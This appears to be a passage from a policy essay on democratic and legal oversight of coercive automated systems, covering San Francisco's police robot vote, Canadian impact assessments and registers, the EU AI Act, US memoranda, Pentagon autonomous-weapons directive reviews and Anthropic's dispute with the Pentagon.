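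### San Francisco's police robots

In 2022 San Francisco's elected Board of Supervisors had to decide whether the city's police could use robots to kill people. A California law passed the year before requires police departments to get approval from their elected governing body, at a public meeting, for a policy on military equipment. San Francisco's police had 17 robots, 12 of them working, and used them mainly to inspect bombs and dangerous places. Officers steered the robots remotely, so they were not autonomous weapons.

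The first draft of the policy did not discuss lethal force by robots. Aaron Peskin, the supervisor who chaired the committee reviewing it, added a sentence forbidding the police to use force against anyone with a robot. The department replaced it with a clause permitting deadly force when a threat to life was imminent and outweighed any other option. Peskin accepted that such a situation might arise, and his committee sent the policy to the full board without opposition. The local news site Mission Local then reported the change.

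The department said it had no plan to fit robots with guns but might send one in with an explosive charge. Dallas police had done this in 2016 to kill a gunman who had shot dead five officers and was refusing to surrender. Supporters of the clause argued that in such a case it would be wrong to risk more officers' lives. Opponents feared that police would use the power more widely, especially against Black residents and other people of colour, and that officers would find it easier to kill from a distance.

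On 29 November the board approved the policy by 8 votes to 3, after amending it so that only a few senior officers could authorise a lethal robot, and only after trying or ruling out other tactics. National and foreign media reported the decision. On 5 December residents protested outside City Hall, joined by the three supervisors who had voted no, and dozens of community groups signed a letter against the policy. The policy needed a second board vote, usually a formality, before it could take effect. On 6 December the board reversed itself, banned the lethal use of robots for the time being and sent the question back to committee. Supervisor Gordon Mar said publicly that he regretted his earlier vote.

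This is good evidence that a public decision can stop a lethal technology before anyone uses it. The board had the power to refuse, and a week between votes gave residents time to make themselves heard. However, information about errors played little part, and the police gave up only an option they might need once in many years, not a tool they used every day.

The case was also unusually easy to notice. State law forced the police to put the rule in writing, the crossed-out sentence showed what they had changed, and a reporter read the document. A robot carrying a bomb is also easy to picture. A change in the threshold of a risk score could affect many more people and still pass as a technical adjustment. Even in this case, the clause passed a committee and the first full vote before public pressure stopped it.

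### Who knows enough, who turns up and who is outvoted

Many people know little about AI, but that is more a reason to publish error rates and allow time for questions before a vote than a reason to leave the decision to the agency. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 53 per cent of Americans said they knew just some or hardly anything about AI. In the nine-country survey, 326 of the 1,000 French respondents did not rate the automatic defence system. The British jurors, however, learned enough in five days to weigh accuracy against explanation. Officials are not always better informed than the public. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt without knowing that it depended on averaging.

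A hearing may also give a distorted picture of what residents want. Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer found in *Neighborhood Defenders* (2019) that people who spoke at planning meetings in Massachusetts were older, more often male and more often homeowners than other voters. Surveillance hearings probably attract different people, but campaign groups and police unions can take part more easily than someone working a night shift. The crowd outside San Francisco's City Hall may not have represented most of the city. In March 2024 the city's voters approved Proposition E by about 54 to 46 per cent. It lets police use new surveillance technology before the supervisors approve it, provided that the police submit a policy within a year. The measure weakened the kind of prior approval that had stopped lethal robots, though it did not authorise the robots themselves.

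That vote was a public decision, and it bears on the hardest objection to such decisions, that a majority may approve coercion it expects others to suffer. A 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about nine in ten people in Britain saw benefits in police face recognition, but 39 per cent of the public and 57 per cent of Black people were concerned about it. People with these concerns could vote in a referendum but could easily be outvoted. Welfare claimants and people awaiting trial are also minorities, often unpopular ones, and foreign civilians have no vote.

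Separate workshops and reports on who is harmed by a system's errors can make a majority aware of the harm, but cannot make it care. A public vote therefore works better as one condition for adopting a system than as sufficient permission to use it. The Dutch parliament had authorised SyRI, for example, but the court in The Hague still struck it down on privacy grounds.

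## Impact assessments, public registers and the EU AI Act

A council that wants to protect an unpopular minority has to know that a system exists and whom its errors would hurt. Governments have tried to provide this information through impact assessments and public registers, and the European Union requires some of them by law. However, the agency that wants the system usually writes the assessment or register entry itself.

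### Scoring a system in Canada

Canadian federal departments complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment twice, at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, and publish the second version. Besides the 65 risk questions, they answer 41 questions about mitigation. The mitigation answers can earn up to 77 points, 10 for consultation and 67 for measures such as bias checks, audit trails and appeals. The system's impact level determines the department's duties. The table lists the main duties in the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

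| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A human | A human |
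| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

A deputy head is a department's most senior official, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. A system can be approved whatever its score. Ministers can refuse a Level IV system, but they belong to the government that wants to use it, and a committee of ministers also approved Robodebt.

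Suppose a department wants software to stop unemployment payments automatically when a claim looks suspicious, and its answers produce these scores.

| Area | Maximum | This system |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 10 |
| System | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 52 | 32 |
| Data | 55 | 28 |
| Total | 169 | 96 |

The total is 57 per cent of the maximum, which puts the system on Level III. An officer would have to make the final decision on each claim, and the deputy head would have to approve the system. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over the 80 per cent needed for a deduction, its score falls by 15 per cent to 81.6, or 48 per cent of the maximum, and the system moves to Level II. A claimant who loses her income is no better off, but the software may now stop payments without an officer's involvement, and the deputy head no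 longer has to approve the system.

The same thing happens to any system with a raw score between about 51 and 58 per cent. The deduction also moves systems that score between about 76 and 88 per cent from Level IV to Level III, where they no longer need ministers' approval. A department can earn the deduction without scoring any points for consultation, because the other measures are together worth 67 points.

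Rewarding departments for building good appeals and testing their data can cancel a stronger safeguard. There is a reasonable case for giving them credit, but it could take another form, such as a faster review, that leaves their level unchanged. The guidance also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. A department that has never studied how its errors affect disabled people could therefore score better than one that has studied them and found a problem. Giving unknown answers the highest score would be an easy correction.

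### What Canadian departments have published

Borthwick (2021), in *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, found that departments had submitted only one assessment by February 2021, and that National Defence had reportedly skipped an assessment. The published total had reached 18 by spring 2024, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, counted 22 that August, nearly half of them from the immigration department.

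It is hard to say how many are missing. Some systems fall outside the directive, including any that departments acquired before April 2020 and have not significantly changed since. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its founding law, even though tax collection is one of the most coercive things a civilian government does.

The quality of the assessments also varies. Officials who oversee them told Kaye that early ones often came from IT departments, whose staff may know little about law or human rights. Departments do not have to work with the central team, though officials think the assessments are better when they do. Departments must also test for bias without knowing how much is too much. A witness who had worked on the directive told a parliamentary committee that people looked for "the bar that they'd need to meet" but that nobody had developed one, according to testimony on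 openparliament.ca.

No assessment is publicly known to have stopped a Canadian federal system. The best-documented effect of the assessments is that outsiders learn more about the systems. Kaye describes how the immigration department published an unusually detailed analysis with its assessment of a tool that sorts applications for youth work permits. The analysis helped William Tao, an immigration lawyer who had criticised the assessments, and his colleagues discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants. A lawyer who knows this can check whether the tool misread a client's history. This is a real improvement, but it came after the department had built the tool.

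### Public registers

Unlike an impact assessment, which describes one system, a register is supposed to list them all. Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, with 409 systems from 42 organisations. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined every entry and found that 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use and that 24.4 per cent of entries did not specify their data practices. Entries rarely explained how staff learn to interpret a result or recognise a failure, and many did not mention uncertainty. One entry covers a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register.

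The Canadian government has more than 200 departments and agencies, so most do not appear in the register, though some may have nothing to report. According to the OECD, the register is also an early version that officials assembled from existing sources, including published assessments and answers to parliamentary questions. It therefore contains less information about systems that nobody had already asked about.

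Britain has used a common form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, since 2021. Each record starts with a short description for the public, followed by details of the owner, the supplier, the data, the risks and the human role in the decision. In February 2024 the government said the standard would be mandatory for central departments, but it did not put the duty in a statute. In January 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records.

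The Home Office's visa "streaming" tool shows what such a record could reveal. From 2015 to 2020 it sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials scrutinised some groups more closely. *When is a decision automated* describes how the practice stayed out of public view until a migrants' rights group and the law firm Foxglove challenged it in 2020. Under pressure from the lawsuit, the Home Office dropped the tool that August, before a court had heard the case. An honest public record would have exposed the use of nationality years earlier, but it would not have required the Home Office to stop.

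A register can also miss the systems that matter most. In 2024 the Department for Work and Pensions had an internal analysis showing that a model for spotting fraud in benefit advances selected some groups more often than others. The public learned of the analysis through a freedom-of-information request rather than a transparency record.

The Netherlands opened its national algorithm register in December 2022, after the childcare benefits affair. Two years later the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and performance, surveyed 70 central government organisations and found 433 AI systems. Only about 5 per cent were in the register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using. Many of the 433 were experiments, and registration was not yet a legal duty, so a missing entry did not necessarily mean that an official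 had broken a rule.

In the United States, an executive order has required civilian agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses since 2020. The Government Accountability Office reported in December 2023 that 20 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, but that only five inventories were comprehensive. The others had gaps or errors, such as a missing project stage. Later inventories were longer and more useful. The one the Department of Homeland Security published in January 2026 disclosed that ICE was using its face recognition app before it had finished assessing the app's effects.

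That disclosure did not stop the app either. No coercive system appears to have ended simply because it was listed in one of these registers. This is unsurprising, because a register only gives information to lawyers, journalists and legislators, who must then find some other way to act on it.

### What the EU AI Act prohibits

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives regulators stronger powers, including the power to impose fines. It bans a few practices and imposes duties on a longer list of "high-risk" uses, including systems that help agencies decide who gets public benefits, help police assess suspects and help courts apply the law.

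The bans have applied since February 2025. One forbids using profiling or personality traits as the sole basis for predicting whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use software to support a human assessment when verifiable facts already link the person to a crime, which narrows the ban considerably. The Act also bans some kinds of social scoring and the building of face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras.

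The EU AI Act allows police to use live biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd, in public places for only three purposes: to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes such as abduction, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The country must first pass a law allowing this, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an urgent case, police can start first but must ask for approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the results.

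These limits are much stricter than those in the *Bridges* judgment, but they do not cover searches of stored pictures, which the Act treats as high-risk. When the high-risk duties apply, police will need authorisation for many such searches, but not for the first identification of a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. That kind of search led Detroit police to Robert Williams. The Act would forbid arresting someone on the match alone, but this rule would have helped Williams only if officers and courts had treated the later line-up as part of the same mistake.

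### Human oversight and rights assessments

Suppliers will have to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, resist automation bias, override their results and stop them. Agencies using these systems must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. Before anyone acts on a biometric match, two people must normally confirm it separately, although national law can waive this for police and border agencies.

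These duties concern what a supervisor is able to do. The EDPS (2025), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, uses a stricter definition that counts oversight as "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. An agency could measure that effect by planting known errors among its cases, but the Act does not specifically require this.

Public bodies must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most high-risk systems. They have to describe how and how often they will use the system, who may be affected, what harm it could do, who will supervise it and how people can complain. They then notify a regulator but do not need its permission to proceed.

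The assessment must therefore be done before the system is used, but the Act does not give the regulator a veto at that point. Nor does it require a hearing for the people affected. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), from a Spanish consumer federation, calls for authorities that can examine these assessments before harm occurs, a way for people to challenge the results, and money for public participation. A claimants' group with two employees cannot study a ministry's technical documents without funding. Agencies would have to pay for these measures and accept delays, but both burdens would usually be small compared with the cost of repaying thousands of wrongful debts.

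### Exclusions and postponement

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. It would not cover a European version of Lavender or Maven used only in war. Under the EU treaties, national security remains the responsibility of each member state. If police use a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use, but a regulator may struggle to find out when this happens.

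Robodebt would probably also fall outside the EU AI Act. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, and dividing an annual income by 26 requires only such a rule. Canada's exemption for automated calculations could exclude it too. Under both instruments, a complicated model with a modest error rate would receive closer scrutiny than simple arithmetic applied unlawfully to hundreds of thousands of people. European data protection law could still restrict a decision made entirely by such a program.

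The high-risk duties for policing, welfare, migration and courts were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. According to slides from the Council of the EU, the European Commission proposed waiting until support was ready, but no later than 2 December 2027 for these uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The amendment moving the duties to those two dates took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. In its proposal, as published by the Austrian Parliament, the Commission also sought to reduce registration duties for suppliers who conclude that their system is not high-risk because it does only narrow or procedural tasks.

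The delay is defensible on practical grounds, since Canadian officials had trouble complying with a directive that set no clear standard, and European agencies might have produced equally empty paperwork. But the delay also gives agencies 16 more months to adopt coercive systems before they have to assess them under the Act. The original law already gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing systems comply, so a tool adopted in 2027 could run for years before it had to comply fully. Governments could have postponed the technical requirements and kept the rights assessment on schedule, because a ministry does not need an engineering standard to identify whom its system may harm.

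As of late 2026, no regulator is known to have used the Act to shut down a police or welfare system. An early test was discouraging. In March 2025, about six weeks after the bans took effect, Hungary's parliament allowed police to use face recognition to identify people at prohibited assemblies, including the Budapest Pride march. Critics said this broke the Act. That depends partly on whether the searches were quick enough to count as live, and the government could argue that police were matching still images afterwards. The march went ahead in June with a very large crowd, and police said they would not punish people for taking part. That decision probably had more to do with the size of the crowd than with the Act.

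### Two American memoranda

American civilian agencies follow instructions on AI from the White House budget office, which changed them after about a year. The Biden administration's memorandum of March 2024 covered AI that affected people's rights or safety. Its requirements, according to Abiri, included public consultation, notice, monitoring, human consideration and remedies. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with a memorandum on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety.

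| | March 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | Agencies must consult affected communities on uses that affect rights | Agencies seek feedback from users and the public where appropriate |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Required for uses that affect rights | No separate requirement |
| Discrimination | Agencies must look for it and reduce it | No separate requirement |
| Testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals | Required | Required |
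| Waivers | An agency's chief AI officer may grant them | An agency's chief AI officer may grant them |
| Deadline | December 2024, with extensions | April 2026 |

The two versions are more alike than their politics suggest. Both require an agency to stop using a system that does not comply and has no waiver. Both allow waivers when a requirement would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and ask agencies to publish a summary of those waivers. Both exclude national security systems. The 2025 version has a single category, which is simpler for agencies to apply, but it weakens the provisions for giving affected people a say and telling them that software was involved.

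A claimant who does not know that software contributed to a decision is unlikely to appeal on that ground, so removing the notice requirement also weakens the appeal. The phrase "principal basis" leaves room for avoidance too, because an agency can say that its officers rely mainly on their own judgement. Only the kind of evidence discussed in the section on human approval could show otherwise.

No agency is publicly known to have ended a coercive system because of either memorandum. There was little time for the first to have this effect, since its main requirements were in force for only about four months. The second gave agencies a year to comply, which helps explain how ICE could use its app in the meantime. Both memoranda are also easy to replace, because Congress does not have to vote on them.

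### How to find systems that never went ahead

Defenders of these instruments can reply that preventing harm leaves little evidence. An official who expects to publish a risk score may drop a bad idea before anyone outside the department hears of it, or remove nationality from a model to avoid an embarrassing answer in the assessment. Such decisions are especially hard to detect in Canada, where departments have to publish assessments only for systems that are about to go live. If assessments had stopped one project in ten, the 22 published by August 2024 would imply two or three abandoned projects, none of which had to appear in the public record.

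Amsterdam's Smart Check is a documented case of successful prevention. The city wanted to use the model to select welfare applications for investigation. Tests of an early version found that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often, so developers adjusted the training data. In a 2023 pilot, the new version instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the project from the start, and the city abandoned it. The assessment was useful largely because the city measured the errors before full adoption and an elected official was willing to stop the project.

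Researchers could look for similar effects elsewhere by comparing the two versions of each Canadian assessment to see whether departments had removed data, added appeals or given officers a larger role. They would also need the first assessments of projects that never reached a second, which they could request under access-to-information law. Interviews could then establish why each of these projects ended, since many fail for lack of money.

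Another test is whether scores cluster just below a threshold, which would suggest that departments were aiming for the lower level. Suppose 12 assessments scored within a few points of the line between Levels II and III. If each were equally likely to fall on either side, ten or more would fall below the line only about 2 per cent of the time. Departments might have produced such a cluster by making their systems safer or by choosing convenient answers, and only the comparison of versions could distinguish the two. Canada may still have too few assessments for this test to work.

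Researchers could also compare complaints and successful appeals for systems that European agencies adopt before and after the Act's December 2027 deadline. But agencies may rush their riskiest systems through before the deadline, which would make the Act look more effective than it is. Publicity can also confuse the results. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, describe an assessment in San José during which a front-page article revealed the computer vision pilot under study. After such coverage, researchers cannot easily tell whether officials are responding to the assessment or to the article.

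A government could avoid most of these problems with a randomised trial. It could send half of its proposed medium-risk systems, chosen by lot, to an independent reviewer with the power to delay them, and leave the other half with the usual self-assessment. After three years, researchers would compare how many projects in each group had been changed or abandoned, and how many decisions tribunals had overturned. If one proposal in ten normally fails and review raises that to one in five, the trial would need about 400 proposals for a good chance of detecting the difference. Few governments have that many in a year, so several would probably have to run the trial together.

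## Military reviews, legislatures and suppliers' limits

Most rules on impact assessments leave out the armed forces, whose systems use the most force. The armed forces review their own weapons instead, mostly in private. Legislatures can tighten those reviews, and companies can refuse to supply software for some uses. In the United States, all of these limits were in dispute in 2026.

### The Article 36 weapons review

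Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would forbid using the new weapon, means or method in some or all circumstances. Its lawyers ask whether a treaty bans that type of weapon, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target. For a drone that recognises tanks, they would need to know how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank in different terrain and weather, and how commanders plan to use it.

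The review comes early and can end in a refusal, so it meets two of the five conditions for adequate deliberation. But the state reviews itself and need not publish the result, and the people the weapon may kill are not heard. Only a minority of the states that joined the protocol are publicly known to have a formal review procedure. The United States never ratified the protocol, though Pentagon rules have required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974.

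Lawyers normally review a weapon's expected use and leave the judgement about each attack to the commander. With an autonomous weapon, these two judgements partly merge because the software picks the target after the commander launches the weapon. The reviewer therefore has to assess in advance a choice that a soldier would otherwise make on the spot.

Lawyers also disagree about whether a program that only ranks targets, as Maven does, is a "means or method of warfare". A state that decides it isn't could thoroughly review a missile without ever reviewing the program that put a building on the target list.

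### Software that changes after approval

If a ministry wants to be 95 per cent confident that a drone's software attacks the wrong kind of object less than once in 1,000 encounters, it needs about 3,000 trials without a single error. Software that errs exactly once in 1,000 encounters would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing that many (0.999<sup>3000</sup>). If the supplier then retrains the software on new pictures, the results apply only to the old version, and the army needs new trials to keep the same confidence. An army that updated its drones every two weeks would need 78,000 trials a year.

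Engineers can reduce this burden by running recorded encounters through each new version in a simulator. But the recordings come from earlier battles, and an enemy that changes its camouflage or decoys can make even unchanged software less accurate. Freezing the software until the next full review would leave known errors in service.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive from 2012, which officials revised in January 2023. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding, which means putting them into operational use. It exempts four groups from this senior review:

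- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected
- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only equipment as targets and an operator can intervene
- weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, under the same two limits
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers

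Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review. The directive does not apply at all to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons.

The table shows the main checks in the senior review.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman |
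| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Training, doctrine and controls have proved adequate |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests under realistic conditions are complete, and engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Monitoring | No separate requirement | Staff can detect changes in surroundings, data or use that might cause failures |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

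In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review.

The exemption for defensive weapons is reasonable because nobody can approve each shot against a salvo of missiles. But the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 were weapons of this general kind, and an aircraft counts as equipment even when it has a crew.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters more, because it depends on a person selecting the targets. The directive sets no minimum time for that selection, so a few seconds per target could be enough.

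The boundary is clearer for the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia. Under the directive, a general class of objects is not a "specific target group". If operators really chose only the petrol station and let the software look for propane tanks, an American version of the drone would have needed senior review. Tan describes a harder case, in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, but the formation scatters before the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may find and attack the tanks one by one.

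An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or the enemy's expected countermeasures, "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. This is a sensible way to handle changing software, but no figure defines "substantially", and the service that owns the weapon has to submit it for review. Suppose a service makes 20 updates, each changing how the software classifies a different 2 per cent of objects. No single update looks substantial, but together they change the classification of 40 per cent of objects.

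The rule also depends on someone noticing the changes. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October Government Accountability Office survey of ten officials who worked on ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The survey cannot show how common this gap is, because some of the projects were at an early stage and the Pentagon has more than 300. However, the Pentagon division that helps teach staff about responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

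The directive does not require officials to publish their approvals or refusals. Tan found no reports that American forces had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no direct Pentagon denial that they had.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define the phrase. Tan cites a 2016 statement in which the United States told the United Nations that the vagueness is deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and where it operates.

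The surrounding rules partly clarify the phrase. Operators need training, controls they can understand, and a clear way to switch the weapon's functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. A commander could therefore exercise the required judgement before launch by choosing a stretch of sea, a two-hour period and a class of enemy vessel, and leave the choice of ship to the software.

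The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons allows more autonomy than many people assume from the department's assurances about a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who studied automation bias, was running the Pentagon office responsible for the directive when the revised version came out in 2023. He told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

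The directive's flexibility is defensible, since a single rule for a missile interceptor and a drone over a city would be too loose for the drone or too strict for the interceptor. But such a flexible standard is hard to enforce. The directive could have set different minimum requirements for different settings, such as a limit on the search area of any weapon used near civilians.

### The update that NSPM-11 ordered

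On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, which he must then review every year. The update had to ensure "deliberate adoption" that respects the chain of command, but also fit a general policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

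A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks a rapid rewrite would pose to American troops, allies and partners. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

The deadline passed on 3 September. By early December no reliable public report had confirmed that Hegseth had issued the update, so the 2023 text remained the latest publicly known version. He may have issued a new one privately, since the memorandum did not require him to publish it. Outsiders cannot tell which requirements have changed, if any, just as they cannot read the new targeting doctrine.

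NSPM-11 made one immediate change by rescinding a 2024 Biden administration memorandum and its guidance. The guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" could have covered early warning, which the policy Congress adopted in 2024 does not directly address.

### Ten-day reviews and a new command

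On 28 September Hegseth signed another memorandum, to speed up the use of weapons that bring down drones. Lawyers must now generally finish their reviews of these weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Officials must give interim approval when tests suggest low or manageable risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth told officials in a corrected version in November to record every delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

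There are good reasons to review counter-drone weapons quickly: unidentified drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, and most counter-drone weapons destroy a machine with nobody in it. Ten days may be ample for a jammer that another service has already reviewed. The memorandum sensibly requires departments to share completed reviews, and it doesn't change the rules on operational use.

But refusing a weapon now takes more work than approving it, as it does for welfare officials who must justify every override. A lawyer who asks for another month of trials creates a record of delay, but approving a weapon too early leaves no comparable record unless something goes wrong. Many of these weapons will also be exempt from senior review because they defend bases against equipment, which will leave legal review as one of the few checks.

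Two days after signing the first version, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon aims to consult Congress on the command's powers by 31 December, send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October.

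A new command of this kind needs a statute, but the planners wrote that if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". His existing powers lawfully allow this. However, if he transferred staff, budgets and drone programmes first, Congress would be voting on an organisation that already mostly existed, and refusing it would be expensive.

### The Senate committee's provisions

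Congress could write the directive's safeguards into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer weaken them alone. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would do much of this. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) traces most of the text to a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted.

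The draft would write the senior review process into law. Weapons would have to let people supervise them, stop an attack and take manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The draft would also forbid using AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for choosing nuclear targets, as Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

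Target records would be especially useful in cases like the Minab strike and the Zaporizhzhia explosion, where the software's role is still unclear. But the committee did not precisely define "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* criticises the draft for not detailing what that judgement would look like, whereas Liang emphasises the new technical requirements. Both descriptions are fair, because a stop button lets an operator intervene but does not establish how much she must know before an attack.

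The committee supported the use of autonomous weapons. Its draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies and would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. Safeguards need staff, but the Pentagon had asked to cut by two thirds the budget of its operational testing office, which would check many of these weapons.

A committee draft is only a recommendation, and both chambers must agree on one text. The House committee had already approved a shorter version that would require the Pentagon to update its own directive but leave more of the content to the department. Liang wrote that summer that it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would become law, and they are not known to have done so. A compromise close to the House version would let Hegseth write, change and waive most of the rules himself.

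### Reviews and parliamentary scrutiny in Britain

Unlike the United States, Britain is bound by Article 36. Military lawyers at a Ministry of Defence centre in Shrivenham review new weapons at several stages of procurement. The ministry published an outline of the process in 2016 but does not publish the reviews.

Britain's 2022 policy on AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which is about as vague as the American standard. In December 2023, after spending most of the year taking evidence on autonomous weapons, a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of them. The government declined two months later, partly because states had not agreed on one.

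The inquiry was public, and its members heard from critics as well as officers but could only make recommendations. Parliament approves the defence budget as a whole and does not vote separately on whether to adopt a particular weapon, so a British minister who wants one faces no more of a veto than Hegseth does.

### The Anthropic dispute

When neither reviewers nor legislators have set a firm limit, a supplier may try to set one. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks. According to its court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped all its restrictions except its bans on using Claude for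 mass surveillance of Americans and in lethal autonomous warfare.

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to require all its AI vendors to accept "any lawful use", but Anthropic still refused. On 27 February Hegseth and Trump announced that they would remove the company from the government's supply chain. American forces attacked Iran the next day, reportedly with Claude running inside Maven.

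On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove the company's products and barred contractors from using them in military work. Because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. The court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* acknowledges that the case touches on "an important public debate" about AI in weapons and surveillance. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused similar temporary relief in April. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military technology during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid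 to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

Lin gave her main ruling on 27 August. The statute defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that a company enforcing its contract in good faith did not fit that description. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the official record justifying the measures "slim".

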